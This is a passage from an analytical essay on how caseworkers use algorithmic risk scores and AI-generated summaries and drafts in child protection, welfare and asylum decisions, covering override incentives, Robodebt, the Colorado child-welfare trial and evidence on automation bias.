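The office could instead ask for a reason in a random 150 cases, after the worker has entered her decision. This would also take seven and a half hours, and nobody could save time by agreeing with the tool, but the office would get reasons for only about 22 departures instead of all 150. It might still want an explanation every time a worker closes a case with a very high score, and accept some extra deference to the tool in those cases.

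The guide suggests that agencies consider peer review of every case where a practitioner disagrees with the tool. A colleague may well notice a bad override, and is probably less intimidating than a supervisor. But like the rule on reasons, this makes disagreeing more work than agreeing, and it misses cases where the worker wrongly followed the tool. An agency could also review a random sample of agreements, and hide the score and the first decision from reviewers so that they give an independent opinion.

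Staff also think about how overriding an algorithm will make them look. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) presents a theoretical model of a worker who wants to seem skilled. If only highly skilled workers overrode the algorithm, their employer would treat an override as a sign of skill. Less skilled workers would then have a reason to override it too, so the employer would never get the best use out of the algorithm.

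Some staff in Allegheny felt the opposite pressure, fearing that frequent overrides would look like a refusal to use the tool. Both pressures give people a reason to choose an answer they do not believe. Better incentives may help. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports that an incentive scheme designed to counter overreliance reduced it significantly among 180 participants. A public agency can't easily pay for each correct decision, but it can stop using the number of overrides to measure performance.

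### Feedback and co-design

The guide recommends that practitioners be able to object to a score as soon as they see it, and that managers tell them what happened as a result. It also says developers can use sound objections as training data. This is difficult because a model that learns from court-ordered removals needs data on whether a removal took place, and a worker's comment that the father is in jail does not supply that. The comment might instead lead someone to correct a record or add an input, as happened when Allegheny's model began to use categories of allegation.

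Most of the feedback Allegheny's workers described had no such result. Some told Kawakami and colleagues that they had given up on improving the tool and now disagreed with it less often. In Snow's interviews, by contrast, the practitioner whose complaints about old data had no effect stopped using the tool. The responses differed possibly because Allegheny monitored overrides, which made the score harder to ignore. Unanswered complaints could therefore lead practitioners to defer to a tool in one office and avoid it in another.

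The guide advises agencies to involve practitioners in designing the interface and how the tool fits into their work, but "not in the technical tool design". That seems reasonable for choosing a statistical method, but it is a mistake if "technical" includes the choice of what to predict. Kawakami and colleagues describe workshops in which Holten Møller and colleagues brought together job-placement caseworkers, data scientists and developers. The data scientists concentrated on predicting long-term unemployment, while the caseworkers wanted fundamentally different kinds of help. An agency that had asked the caseworkers only about screen layout would not have learned this.

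The guide also suggests testing early versions with volunteers, because the staff who will use the tool may reject it if they see too many mistakes. This might make them more likely to accept the tool, but it deprives them of an early chance to see the kinds of failure they will later have to recognise in real cases.

Once a tool is in use, the guide encourages staff to adapt it to their own way of working. One of Snow's interviewees knew that her tool's data were out of date, so she sensibly used it only to pick out children who might need attention. She then gave partner organisations two weeks' notice before a meeting to collect current information. But if one worker reads the score before the file and another reads it afterwards, the timing experiments suggest that the same score will influence the first worker's decision more. There is therefore a good case for having all staff see the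 score at the same point in their work, even if agencies let them vary how they use it.

### Discouraging deference, "but not too much"

Snow found that some organisations warned against deference so strongly that staff thought they should not rely on the tool at all. The guide therefore recommends phrases such as "not gospel" rather than a warning never to use the tool to make a decision. This is sensible, but it gives managers no way to tell whether their warnings are still too strong. Switch rates, which measure how often staff change their first answer after seeing the tool's score, would help. If staff almost never switch, even when the tool is right, the warnings may be too strong. If they switch as readily when the tool is wrong as when it is right, changing the wording will not solve the problem, and staff need better ways to check the score.

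The guide illustrates the danger of deference with the story of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who doubted a computer warning of an American missile attack in 1983. He was right to doubt it, because the system had detected only five missiles, which seemed to him too few for a real attack, and the warning was false. Trainees who hear only this story may conclude that it is wise to distrust the machine, so they should also hear about someone who dismissed a correct warning.

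The guide's advice on deference fits awkwardly with its advice on promoting the tool. Managers and leaders are supposed to explain the tool's value, and staff champions are supposed to promote it to colleagues, but the same managers are also supposed to tell people not to defer to it. Those messages are compatible in principle, but staff also notice what managers check. One Allegheny worker explained that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". For staff with that worry, a reminder that the score is only advice may have little effect.

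The guide also makes the champions a source of continuing feedback on the tool. People whose role is to promote a tool are poorly placed to collect complaints about it. It would be better to give that job to someone not responsible for uptake, and to have managers discuss good overrides as openly as cases where the tool helped.

### Designers' discretion and workers' blame

Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis argued in 2002, using Dutch student grants and traffic fines as examples, that computerisation moves discretion from the officials who decide individual cases to the people who design the software. Dedyaev (2026) points out in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* that an official could soften a rule for one person, but once the rule is in the software, someone has to redesign the system to soften it.

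Decision support still lets a worker override the score. But an override affects only one family, while the designers' choices of what to predict and where to set the threshold affect every family. The right to override is therefore a poor substitute for influence over the design. One advantage of central choices is that an agency can publish them and change them for everyone at once, which is difficult with the habits of a hundred workers. In practice, though, the change can be very slow. Dedyaev reports that a single administrative decision activated MiDAS, a Michigan system that falsely accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud. Reversing that decision took nine years and a $20 million settlement.

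A worker with little control can also end up with most of the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human operator absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it. For example, a screener may have half an hour, a score she can't inspect and a manager who dislikes overrides. If she follows a low score and a child comes to harm, the agency can say that the decision was hers.

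Giving a practitioner the formal right to override an algorithm without the time or information to use it makes her look responsible for decisions she cannot properly check. Ben Green's survey of 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms, cited by Dedyaev, found that such oversight often provides no meaningful control and may lend legitimacy to the algorithm's output. Whatever the legal tests for real human involvement require, an agency that investigates a bad decision should examine the threshold, the workload and the pressure on overrides as well as the worker's conduct.

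### Skills that fade

The right to override is also less useful if staff can no longer judge a case on their own. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) cites research by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua finding that workers often reduce their effort as AI tools improve. These workers have not necessarily lost skill, though, and their effort may return when the tool is gone.

More direct evidence comes from a 2025 study of four Polish colonoscopy centres. Doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28 percent of examinations before the centres introduced an AI aid and in 22 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. Spotting a growth on a screen is also very different from assessing a family. In Allegheny, junior screeners who had only ever worked with the tool were not detectably worse at compensating for its errors.

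An agency could guard against the risk by having staff decide a random share of cases without a score. This would keep them in practice, and comparing those cases with the rest would show whether unaided decisions were getting worse. However, some families would miss out on whatever benefit the score brings. The agency could instead ask staff to record a judgment before they see the score, so that every case still gets one, though people may put less thought into a first answer when they know help is coming.

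### Whose agency?

Giving workers more freedom does not necessarily give more to the people they make decisions about. *Designing Human-Centered Algorithms for the Public Sector* (2022) describes an American child-welfare system in which caseworkers watch parents too closely and parents have little say in decisions. A worker who is free to set aside an unfairly high score can also set aside a low one because she dislikes the family. Kentucky's judges used their freedom more often against Black defendants with moderate risk scores.

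How much this matters depends on who bears the consequences of a mistake. Dedyaev contrasts MiDAS with a homelessness prevention programme in Los Angeles County that deliberately places the cost of errors on the state. If the Los Angeles model wrongly selects someone, the county spends money on a person who would have kept their home anyway, whereas an error by MiDAS meant that an innocent person was accused of fraud. An official's right to override a system like MiDAS is not enough. The accused person also needs to see the evidence and have an effective way to challenge it, including when the official agrees with the software.

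### Robodebt

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff understood an error but could not get anyone to fix it. The scheme used simple arithmetic, not a predictive model. It compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with annual figures from the tax office. If a recipient did not supply more detail, the system could spread the annual income evenly over 26 fortnights, even though the benefit depended on income in each fortnight.

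Suppose someone earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging her earnings over the year gives A$500 a fortnight, even for the fortnights when she earned nothing. The system could then calculate that she had been overpaid and owed the government money.

Before the scheme, compliance officers investigated such discrepancies and could ask employers for missing details. Under Robodebt, it was largely up to recipients to prove they did not owe the money, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. Officers who still handled cases could see some of the debts were wrong. One of them, Colleen Taylor, wrote to the head of her department in 2017 to explain the problem. Managers responded to her, but the averaging continued.

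No one outside the programme had both a duty to investigate objections like Taylor's and the power to suspend the debts in the meantime. Training would not have helped Taylor, who understood the method's flaw better than the people defending it. A feedback channel would not have been enough either, since her message had reached the top of the department. Government lawyers had also doubted the legality of averaging in 2014, before the scheme began. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, while a legal challenge was before the Federal Court. By then it had unlawfully claimed debts from more than 400,000 people.

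## Tools that write summaries and drafts for caseworkers

Robodebt's officers could see that some debts were wrong, but errors can be much harder to notice when a tool writes the documents that officials work from. Agencies now use large language models to write up home visits, summarise interviews, answer policy questions and draft decisions. These models generate text from patterns learned from vast amounts of writing.

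A caseworker can form her own view of a family before she looks at a risk score, but for anyone who does not go back to the source, a summary is the evidence. What it includes and leaves out can influence a decision even if it recommends nothing, so there may be nothing to override. Workers can edit the text, but an agency that counts edits cannot tell from the count whether an unchanged draft was accurate or whether nobody read it properly. Counting how often workers agree with a score has the same problem.

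### One home visit, from recording to assessment

Suppose a social worker visits an eight-year-old boy and his mother and records the conversation on her phone. The boy glances at his mother as he says he likes sleeping at his gran's because it is quiet there when his parents are shouting. Software produces a transcript and a summary. The social worker approves the summary as her case note, and a month later a colleague uses it to assess the family's needs.

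| Step | What could go wrong | Who could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | The glance makes no sound, and the boy may say less because of the phone | The social worker, who was in the room |
| Transcript | The software mishears the boy or attributes his words to his mother | The social worker, from memory or the recording |
| Summary | It reports that he enjoys staying with his grandmother and omits the shouting | The social worker, if she compares it with the transcript or her memory |
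| Case note | She skims the summary, finds nothing false and approves it | The family, if they see it; a manager would see only a fluent note |
| Assessment | The colleague lists the grandmother as a source of support and finds no sign of conflict | Hardly anyone, unless somebody talks to the boy again |

Every sentence in that summary is true, so the omission is harder to catch than an invention would be. A reader can catch an invention by checking each sentence of the summary against the transcript, but to catch an omission she has to read the whole transcript, which the summary was supposed to spare her. The social worker can rely partly on her memory of the visit, which her colleague doesn't have.

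People also leave things out of their notes, especially when they write them late at night. A fair test would compare the errors in generated notes with those in notes written by people, and none of the casework studies below does this.

### Transcription in social care

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed 39 people in England and Scotland, mostly social workers who had used transcription tools. Its researcher Oliver Bruff presented the results in CELCIS's webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* Some social workers had halved the time they spent on documents, while others occasionally saved two or three minutes. Many also felt more present in meetings because they no longer had to take notes.

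One AI-generated record described suicidal thoughts that nobody had mentioned. The social worker removed the passage and told the researchers that it "could have had implications further on down the road" if left in, according to Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*. Another interviewee had seen wrong names and talk about a cat in children's files because colleagues had not proofread properly.

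Some social workers spent two minutes checking the notes for glaring errors, while others checked line by line and saved no time. Nobody reported leaving errors in their own records, but some had noticed them in colleagues' records. The reports about colleagues are probably more reliable, because people don't know about the errors they miss. The interviews cannot show how common such errors are, and the councils' own evaluations mostly measured efficiency. One manager wanted to test whether the time saved would let social workers make two home visits a day instead of one, which would leave less time to check the notes from each visit.

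Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland chose not to give social workers more cases, although its pilot found savings of up to nine hours a week. Social workers must edit every note, and managers do further checks. The council trained 1,100 staff and let them decide whether to use the tool, and about 300 use it regularly. Stephen Morgan, who runs the service, compares the tool to a Dictaphone and a typist. The comparison fits transcription but not summarising, because a typist does not normally choose which parts of a conversation to leave out.

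### Asylum interviews and country policy

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, tested two tools in 2024 and published the results in its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). One summarises interview transcripts, which can run to more than 50 pages. The other finds and summarises official notes on conditions in applicants' home countries. According to a legal opinion reported by the Electronic Immigration Network, both tools create new text for the decision-maker rather than just organising existing sources.

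The summary pilot had two eight-week phases. The tool went to 60 decision-makers in the first phase and 45 in the second, and each phase had a comparison group of 15. Participants logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. Decision-makers with the tool spent an average of 23 minutes (32 percent) less time reviewing transcripts, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72.

The Home Office says that the summary does not replace any stage of the process. If so, officials must save the 23 minutes by reading the transcript faster or rereading less of it, and the evaluation doesn't show which. An official who uses the summary to refresh her memory of an interview she already knows well loses little, but one who skips pages she has never read depends on the summary for their contents.

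Specialists checked every summary before decision-makers saw it, and removed the 9 percent that were inaccurate or incomplete. Reviewers later examined a sample of decisions and found that similar proportions in both groups met the quality standard. The Home Office concludes that the tool did not affect decision quality. That conclusion applies at most to summaries that a specialist has already approved, and the evaluation does not report the sample size or the proportions. None of the 11 decision-makers interviewed thought that the summaries had influenced them, but people can misjudge this, as Snow's interviewee with the five warning flags did.

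In the policy search pilot, 50 decision-makers used the tool and 30 did not. The tool saved an average of 37 minutes per case, and decision quality again looked similar. The evaluation did not measure how often the tool's answers were wrong. In a survey, 79 percent of users said they were confident that the tool represented the policy notes accurately, but the Los Angeles chatbot trial showed that users' impressions of accuracy can be unreliable.

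Illingworth (2026) reports in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that the search tool went to all asylum caseworkers in July 2025 and the summary tool followed in April 2026. The Home Office checked 203 summaries and 45 failed, a rate of 22 percent, which is more than twice the pilot's. If the sample was random, the true rate is probably between 17 and 28 percent, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. However, the Home Office has not published its marking form, and "failed" may cover different faults from those the pilot counted.

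The loss of the pilot's safeguard matters more than the exact rate. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation by the digital rights group Open Rights Group, found that specialists had checked only 0.3 percent of the summaries generated between April and July. This means a decision-maker is usually the first person who could notice a bad summary. Applicants can correct the record of their interview, but they never see the summary and nobody tells them it exists. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) warns that summaries may be less accurate when the applicant's first language is not English.

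The Home Office maintains that trained caseworkers make every decision, and has promised updated evaluations. The borders inspector was considering whether to investigate the tools in October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

### Drafted rulings in Nevada

Nevada's employment department uses a Google system to draft rulings on unemployment appeals. After a referee hears an appeal by video, the system compares the transcript with earlier cases and the law and recommends a decision (Route Fifty, *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals*, 2025). The referee checks the draft and either approves or changes it.

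Officials said in The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* that the system needs five minutes to write a draft and that review adds 10 to 30 minutes. Without the system, a ruling takes from 10 minutes to several hours. A three-hour case could therefore take about half an hour, but a ten-minute case would take longer than before. *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an award entry by the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation, claims a reduction of up to 75 percent. The department made that claim before the system's full launch and gave no error rates.

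When staff tested the system on old appeals, it sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and missed information in some of the documents. The department's director says both faults are fixed. Under the contract, the system would pass if state workers judged nine in ten of its drafts correct, so it could get 100 of every 1,000 appeals wrong and still pass. If referees caught 70 of those 100 errors, 30 people would still get a wrong ruling. The department has not published how often referees make mistakes on their own, so it is unclear whether that is worse than before. *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent, says the system is now in use, but no results from live cases have appeared.

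The referee is well placed to spot errors because she heard the case. But as with a default decision, agreeing with the system is less work than disagreeing. She can approve a draft in minutes, while rejecting it may mean writing a new ruling, which could take hours longer in a complex case.

### Chatbots and the effect of citations

In the Los Angeles trial by Gosciak and colleagues, wrong suggestions roughly halved caseworkers' accuracy. Caseworkers took a median of 37 seconds per question with suggestions and 38 seconds without them. Experience was only weakly related to accuracy, so an agency cannot assume that its experienced staff will catch the errors. The real chatbot that inspired the study answered 85 percent of the study's questions correctly.

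In a separate 14-week pilot of that chatbot with 61 caseworkers, about 65 percent of those with access used it. In *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, Chen, Esposito and colleagues report an average of 14 questions each, about one a week, and say that use fell over time. Caseworkers told the developer, Nava PBC, that the chatbot lacked local information such as nearby shelters and that they wanted every answer to show when it was last updated.

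The chatbot cited its sources, and some Home Office staff wanted the interview summaries to do the same. References make a claim quicker to check, but they don't reveal omissions and can make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors raised their accuracy from 71 to 83 percent with a language model's help. When the model's answer carried a citation that seemed to support it, the share of correct advice the doctors adopted rose from 34 to 77 percent, but their resistance to wrong advice fell from 92 to 35 percent. The citations were not randomly assigned, so the wrong answers that seemed well supported may also have been harder to recognise.

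The evidence from casework is much stronger on time than on errors or decisions:

| Tool | Time saved | Errors found | Errors corrected | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asylum summaries, pilot | 23 minutes per case | 9% of summaries | Specialists removed all of these | Similar quality in a sample |
| Asylum summaries, after launch | No figure | 45 of 203 checked | Unknown | Unknown |
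| Asylum policy search, pilot | 37 minutes per case | Not measured | Not measured | Similar quality in a sample |
| Social care transcription | From nothing to half of document time | Examples, but no rate | Some caught, some left on file | Not measured |
| Nevada drafts | Large for complex cases, none for the simplest | Wrong law and missed documents in testing | Agency says it fixed both | Unknown |
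| Chatbot trial | None | Researchers planted them | Caseworkers answered 19% correctly despite wrong suggestions | Test questions only |

### Applying the three principles to text

The local details that these tools are most likely to lose are often a person's own words. Social workers described generated notes as "very academic and very formal", and one called her tool's way of referring to children horrific. An agency could require notes to quote what a child said about the main concern, and could test the software on local accents and conversations held through an interpreter before launch. Agencies also need to test the tools separately on long case files. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study with a large Canadian child-welfare agency, found that language models could trace themes through a case but could not correctly identify which case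 notes were relevant to the family's goals. This was especially true in complex cases, which are probably the ones workers most want summarized.

To understand a writing tool, staff need to know what instructions it follows and what kinds of error it makes in their type of document. A single error rate helps little if it counts a misspelt name and an invented suicide risk equally. Recidiviz's *How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully* describes a better approach, in which reviewers grade errors by seriousness and the tool must meet stricter limits at each stage of its release. Training could use the same grades and include summaries that omit something important, since trainees who practise only on summaries with invented details will learn to look only for those.

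Preserving caseworkers' agency mostly means allowing enough time for review. A drafting tool saves the time it takes to write a document by hand, minus the time it takes to generate and check a draft. If a note takes 40 minutes to write and 5 to generate, the tool saves 25 minutes when the check takes 10, and nothing when the check takes 35. A manager who expects to save the full 35 minutes has left no time for checking.

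Agencies can still save time by checking some things more thoroughly than others. A worker could compare every statement about danger, self-harm or an allegation with the source, and skim the rest. Before opening the draft, she could also write down the three things that mattered most in the visit, then see whether the draft includes them. This takes a minute or two and would have shown that the draft left out the shouting. It also keeps her in the habit of judging a visit for herself. Colleagues who were not at the visit cannot check the notes from memory, so the agency would have to keep the transcript and check a random sample of notes against it.

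The public also seems to care that social workers check AI notes, a step that some complete in two minutes. Meers, Leishman and Salter (2026), in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, randomly assigned English carers to read about a needs assessment with handwritten notes, AI notes that a social worker checked, or AI notes with no mention of a check. When no check was mentioned, ratings fell sharply on almost every measure. Carers rated the process with checked AI notes as more transparent but less private than the process with handwritten notes.

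### Which findings on scores carry over

Gosciak and colleagues found that people also accept wrong advice when it comes as a short chatbot answer. No comparable trial has tested whether caseworkers notice what a summary leaves out.

Allegheny's screeners compensated for wrong scores when they could consult the family's records. A Nevada referee who heard the appeal or a social worker who made the visit may similarly correct errors in a draft, but there is less reason to expect this of a colleague who has only the note. Selective adherence could also take a new form, with workers noticing false sentences that contradict their view of a family and overlooking those that fit it. This too is untested in casework.

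Researchers can measure switch rates for drafted decisions if the referee records her ruling before she opens the draft. A summary has no single answer to switch to, so researchers would have to plant errors and omissions in summaries of old cases. They could give some workers only the summary and others the transcript as well, then count how many faults each group found and how many faults changed the decision. Such tests will still be needed as models improve, because staff may check less carefully as errors become rarer.

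## Whether workers with a score decide better

Researchers can plant errors to test whether workers notice a tool's mistakes, but to learn whether families end up better off, they have to follow real families after the decision. They have begun to do so for risk scores, mostly in child protection.

The most demanding standard is complementarity, which means that a person with a tool decides better than either alone. A tool can improve a person's decisions without meeting this standard. In the Los Angeles experiment, the best chatbots helped caseworkers a great deal, but the caseworkers who used them still scored well below the chatbots alone.

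Suppose a worker and a tool each judge the same 100 yes-or-no cases:

| Who is right | Cases |
|---|---|
| Both | 55 |
| Only the worker | 15 |
| Only the tool | 20 |
| Neither | 10 |

Alone, the worker gets 70 right and the tool gets 75. If she follows the tool in all 35 disagreements, she also gets 75. To do better, she has to reject more of its wrong answers than of its right ones. If she rejects 12 of the 15 wrong answers and 4 of the 20 right ones, she gets 83 right. However accurate the tool is, she can correct few of its mistakes if she makes the same ones.

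In child protection, nobody knows all the outcomes needed to fill in such a table, because a team that investigates a family or closes a referral never learns what the other choice would have led to. A randomised trial avoids this problem when comparing teams with and without a score, but few agencies could add a third arm in which the score alone decides. Colorado law, for example, requires an investigation of some allegations whatever the score, and workers need evidence other than the score to investigate. Researchers therefore have to estimate how the tool would have done alone.

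### The Colorado trial

*Better Together?* (current version February 2026) reports a trial that Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills ran in a large Colorado county. From November 2020 to March 2022, the software showed teams a score for randomly chosen households and withheld it for the others. A household stayed in its group if someone reported it again, so control families did not get scores on later reports. The sample covers 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals.

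Teams with access to the score did not have to open it, but their notes show that they did in at least 73 percent of cases. Grimon and Mills compared all the children whose teams had access with all those whose teams did not, whether or not the score was opened. This avoids bias from teams opening the score more readily for certain families, but it probably understates the effect of reading it.

The main outcomes came from hospitals across the state, so they did not depend on the agency's own decisions. Grimon and Mills built a "harm index" from six counts: urgent admissions, injuries, avoidable emergency visits, visits related to drugs or alcohol, assault or self-harm, and diagnosed maltreatment. They began counting 30 days after a family entered the trial, because an investigation can itself lead to a child seeing a doctor about an old injury.

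Children whose teams had access to the score had 21 percent fewer injury admissions, about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. The other five counts were lower too, and the index was 0.05 standard deviations lower. For comparison, children who entered foster care during the trial had an index 0.46 standard deviations higher than the rest. Access did not change the overall investigation rate of about 30 percent, so the improvement did not come from investigating more families.

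The evidence is less secure than the size of these effects suggests. The result for the index only just meets the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.046), and the result for injuries narrowly misses it (p = 0.068). The 95 percent confidence interval for injury admissions runs from a fall of about 43 percent to a rise of about 2 percent. Grimon and Mills registered the six counts in advance, but not how they would combine them. Most other ways of combining them gave similar results. A simple count of hospital visits in any of the six categories fell by 13 percent (p = 0.10).

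In the most striking result, access to the tool cut the share of children with index values in the worst one percent by 60 percent, from 1.5 to 0.6 percent (p = 0.004). If the two arms of the trial were about the same size, that is roughly 35 children in the arm without access and 14 in the arm with it. Grimon and Mills did not plan this analysis in advance, and it depends on a few dozen children who were hospitalized very often. Their cost estimate also relies on it. They assume that the tool prevented the maltreatment of about 20 children and saved the public at least $62,500 for each, or $1.25 million in all, compared with a cost of about $280,000 over two years.

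For 11 percent of the children assigned to the group with access, teams tried to open the score but found it temporarily unavailable. These children fared about the same as the control group, which supports the idea that the score itself made the difference.

Rhema Vaithianathan, who led the tool's development, and Emily Putnam-Hornstein lead the research programme that the study belongs to. Vaithianathan is not an author of the study, but her centre supplied the scores and the record of which families were in each group.

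### Better choices at the same rate

If teams investigated as many families as before, they must have helped children by choosing different families. Grimon and Mills tested this by looking at the children teams did not investigate.

Suppose each arm of a trial has 100 children, 10 of whom are in danger, and teams in both arms investigate 30. Teams without a score find 4 of the 10, leaving 6 in danger among the 70 children whose referrals they close. Teams with a score find 7, leaving 3. Closed referrals therefore turn out better in the arm with a score, even though nobody investigated them. Since both arms started with the same number of children in danger, the difference has to come from the choice of whom to investigate.

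In the trial, among children whose referrals teams closed, the harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower when teams had access to the score, a result of borderline significance. Some of these families received voluntary services, so better use of those services could explain part of the difference. The injuries investigators found are also consistent with better decisions by teams with access. Although they did not normally know the score, investigators found injuries on 6 percent of the children they visited in the control group and about 11 percent in the group with access.

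Yet teams investigated children at about the same rate whatever their score, with or without the tool. An earlier draft had reported that access made teams slightly less likely to favour high-scoring children (p = 0.098). Grimon and Mills now attribute this "statistical anomaly" to 544 children whose referrals went to overflow meetings where nobody consulted the tool, and they have removed these children from the sample. Removing them seems reasonable as long as the availability of a score did not affect a referral's chance of going to an overflow meeting.

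With access to the score, teams seem to have investigated a similar share of the highest-scoring children but picked out the ones in more danger. When teams closed the referral of a child with a score of 20, the child's later harm index was, on average, almost 0.6 standard deviations above the mean in the control group and about 0.1 above it when teams had the score, though this difference too is only marginally significant (p = 0.070).

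This makes sense because a high risk is not always a good reason for another investigation. The agency had already investigated 30 percent of the highest-scoring children in the previous year, and another visit might add little for them. A child with a lower score may gain more from a first visit. The team has to judge whether stepping in would change the outcome the tool predicts.

For clues about how the score helped, Grimon and Mills sorted the wording of the teams' notes into 131 topics and trained a model to predict from them whether a team had access to the score. The model did only slightly better than guessing, with an area under the curve of 0.55, so the discussions changed little overall. But teams with access were 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4 points more likely to use words about time, such as "new" or "prior". The researchers interpret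 this to mean that the score summed up the family's history, so the team could focus on asking what had changed. Teams may also have used some of these words to talk about the score itself, which everyone knew was based on the past.

The benefit appeared almost entirely in complicated cases:

| Type of case | Share of children | Change in harm index, these cases | Change in harm index, other cases |
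|---|---|---|---|
| Notes express uncertainty | 52% | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Discussion of 15 minutes or more | 27% | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Hospital visit in the previous 180 days | 16% | −0.32 | 0.00 |

The team already knew whether it had a score when it became uncertain or discussed a case at length, so the tool could have affected which cases counted as complicated. But the tool did not change how often either happened, and the hospital visits came before the referral, so the tool could not have affected them. The children in all three groups were also in more danger to begin with, so there was more harm to prevent.

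In the Douglas County transcripts, by contrast, the score seldom changed a decision. The two findings are easier to reconcile if the Colorado tool worked by redirecting caseworkers' attention, because a caseworker who looks harder at a child's circumstances may never mention the score when explaining her decision.

### How the tool might have done alone

To estimate the result for the tool alone, Grimon and Mills imagined a rule that investigates the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. They applied it to the control group, where teams had decided without a score. This divides the children into four groups:

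| Team's decision | Tool's decision | What the researchers used |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Investigate | The observed outcome |
| Close | Close | The observed outcome |
| Investigate | Close | The observed outcome, on the assumption that the child would have been no worse off without an investigation |
| Close | Investigate | The observed outcome, improved by an assumed benefit from investigation |

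The third row favours the tool, since it can leave these children alone without harming them. For the fourth row, the researchers tried a range of benefits. Teams with the score did slightly better than this generous version of the tool for any benefit below one standard deviation. That is about twice the gap in harm between children who entered foster care and those who did not. For larger benefits, the results were similar.

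However, the difference between the teams and the tool was not statistically significant. The trial provides reasonable evidence that teams with a score did better than teams without one, but weaker evidence that they did better than the tool would have done alone. Grimon and Mills describe people and the algorithm as complementary in this setting, which is a stronger claim than their estimates support.

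They also asked whether the county should require an investigation above a certain score, as Allegheny does by default. Without the tool, such a rule might have helped, because teams were closing the referrals of some high-scoring children who later came to serious harm. Once teams could see the score, the children they did not investigate were in little more danger than average, so a rule would have added many investigations with little benefit.

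### Trials in Northampton and Douglas counties

In Northampton County, Pennsylvania, supervisors acted on high scores. Baron and colleagues randomised access to a score over 14 months and found that access increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for other children. Families also had fewer later maltreatment referrals, and the score did not appear to widen racial disparities in decisions or outcomes.

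Removal can harm a child as well as protect one, so more placements are not in themselves an improvement. The fall in later referrals is better evidence of a benefit, but it may exaggerate the benefit because a child in foster care is no longer at home for neighbours or teachers to worry about. Services, however, could raise referrals by bringing families into contact with more people who are likely to report a concern.

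In the Colorado trial, hospital visits fell, but later referrals did not change significantly. The point estimates suggested fewer new referrals from the police, whose reports investigators often confirm, and more from schools, but neither change was significant. Using only the agency's records, Grimon and Mills would have found no clear benefit for children.

The two trials suggest that a score may help a supervisor identify which families need more intervention, or help a team choose among families with similar scores. The counties differed in too many ways to say why one pattern appeared in Northampton and the other in Colorado.

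The Douglas County trial was less informative about outcomes. Its researchers, who had no part in building the tool, randomised which teams had access on a given day. A family could therefore be in the control group for one referral and have a score for the next, which makes any long-term comparison less clear. The pandemic also disrupted the trial. According to Grimon and Mills, discussions were slightly shorter and there was some change in investigation rates, but the trial was too small to detect effects on children's later outcomes. Eiermann and colleagues report that workers with a score became slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases but no less likely to close low-risk ones.

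They also describe the effects of such tools in earlier research, including a multi-county study from 2024, as uneven across jurisdictions and often smaller than expected. An agency therefore can't assume that its results will resemble those of the most successful trial.

### Racial disparities

In the Colorado control group, Black children with below-median scores were 60 percentage points more likely to face an investigation than other children with similar scores. When workers had access to the tool, the two rates were about the same. This result is uncertain because the sample included only 170 Black children, and some comparison groups had as few as 23. Across all scores, the investigation rate for Black children fell by an estimated 13 points, but this estimate is also imprecise.

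Gaps in harm between children of different races, ethnicities, sexes and family incomes also appeared to shrink, by 50 to 80 percent, but none of these reductions is statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills traced to an error in how a statistical command handled their data.

If workers had followed the tool's score alone, they would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than teams did without the tool. The score relies heavily on a family's past contact with the agency, so following it alone would tend to send investigators back to the same families.

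Rittenhouse and colleagues used a much larger sample from Allegheny County, comparing 79,725 discretionary referrals from before and after the tool's launch. They call a referral Black if it lists at least one Black child, and white if it lists a white child and no Black children. About half of all referrals in the sample involve a Black child.

| Gap between Black and white referrals | Before the tool | Narrowed by |
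|---|---|---|
| Investigation rate | 10.9 points | 3.3 points |
| Investigation rate, similar referrals with the same score | 6.4 points | 3.1 points |
| Investigation rate, scores of 18 to 20 | 9.2 points | 6.0 points |
| Removal from home within three months | 3.5 points | 1.7 points |

The estimate for removals is only marginally significant. The overall gap in investigations also widened again after narrowing at first, although the improvement among high-scoring referrals lasted. The county investigates those referrals by default, so Rittenhouse and colleagues reasonably suspect that the default matters more than the score. In Colorado, which had no such default, the gap narrowed among children with low scores instead.

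A smaller gap can come from investigating fewer Black families or more white ones. NCCPR (2019), an American advocacy group that opposes needless investigations and removals, made this objection to an earlier evaluation of the Allegheny tool. It argued that agencies should treat Black families more like white families, "not the other way around".

The objection fits the highest-scoring referrals, where investigations rose more for white families than for Black ones, but not the overall figures. In the simplest comparison, the investigation rate fell by about 4 percentage points for Black referrals and by less than 1 point for white ones. From 2015 to 2019, removals fell by about 1.4 points for Black referrals and rose by about half a point for white ones.

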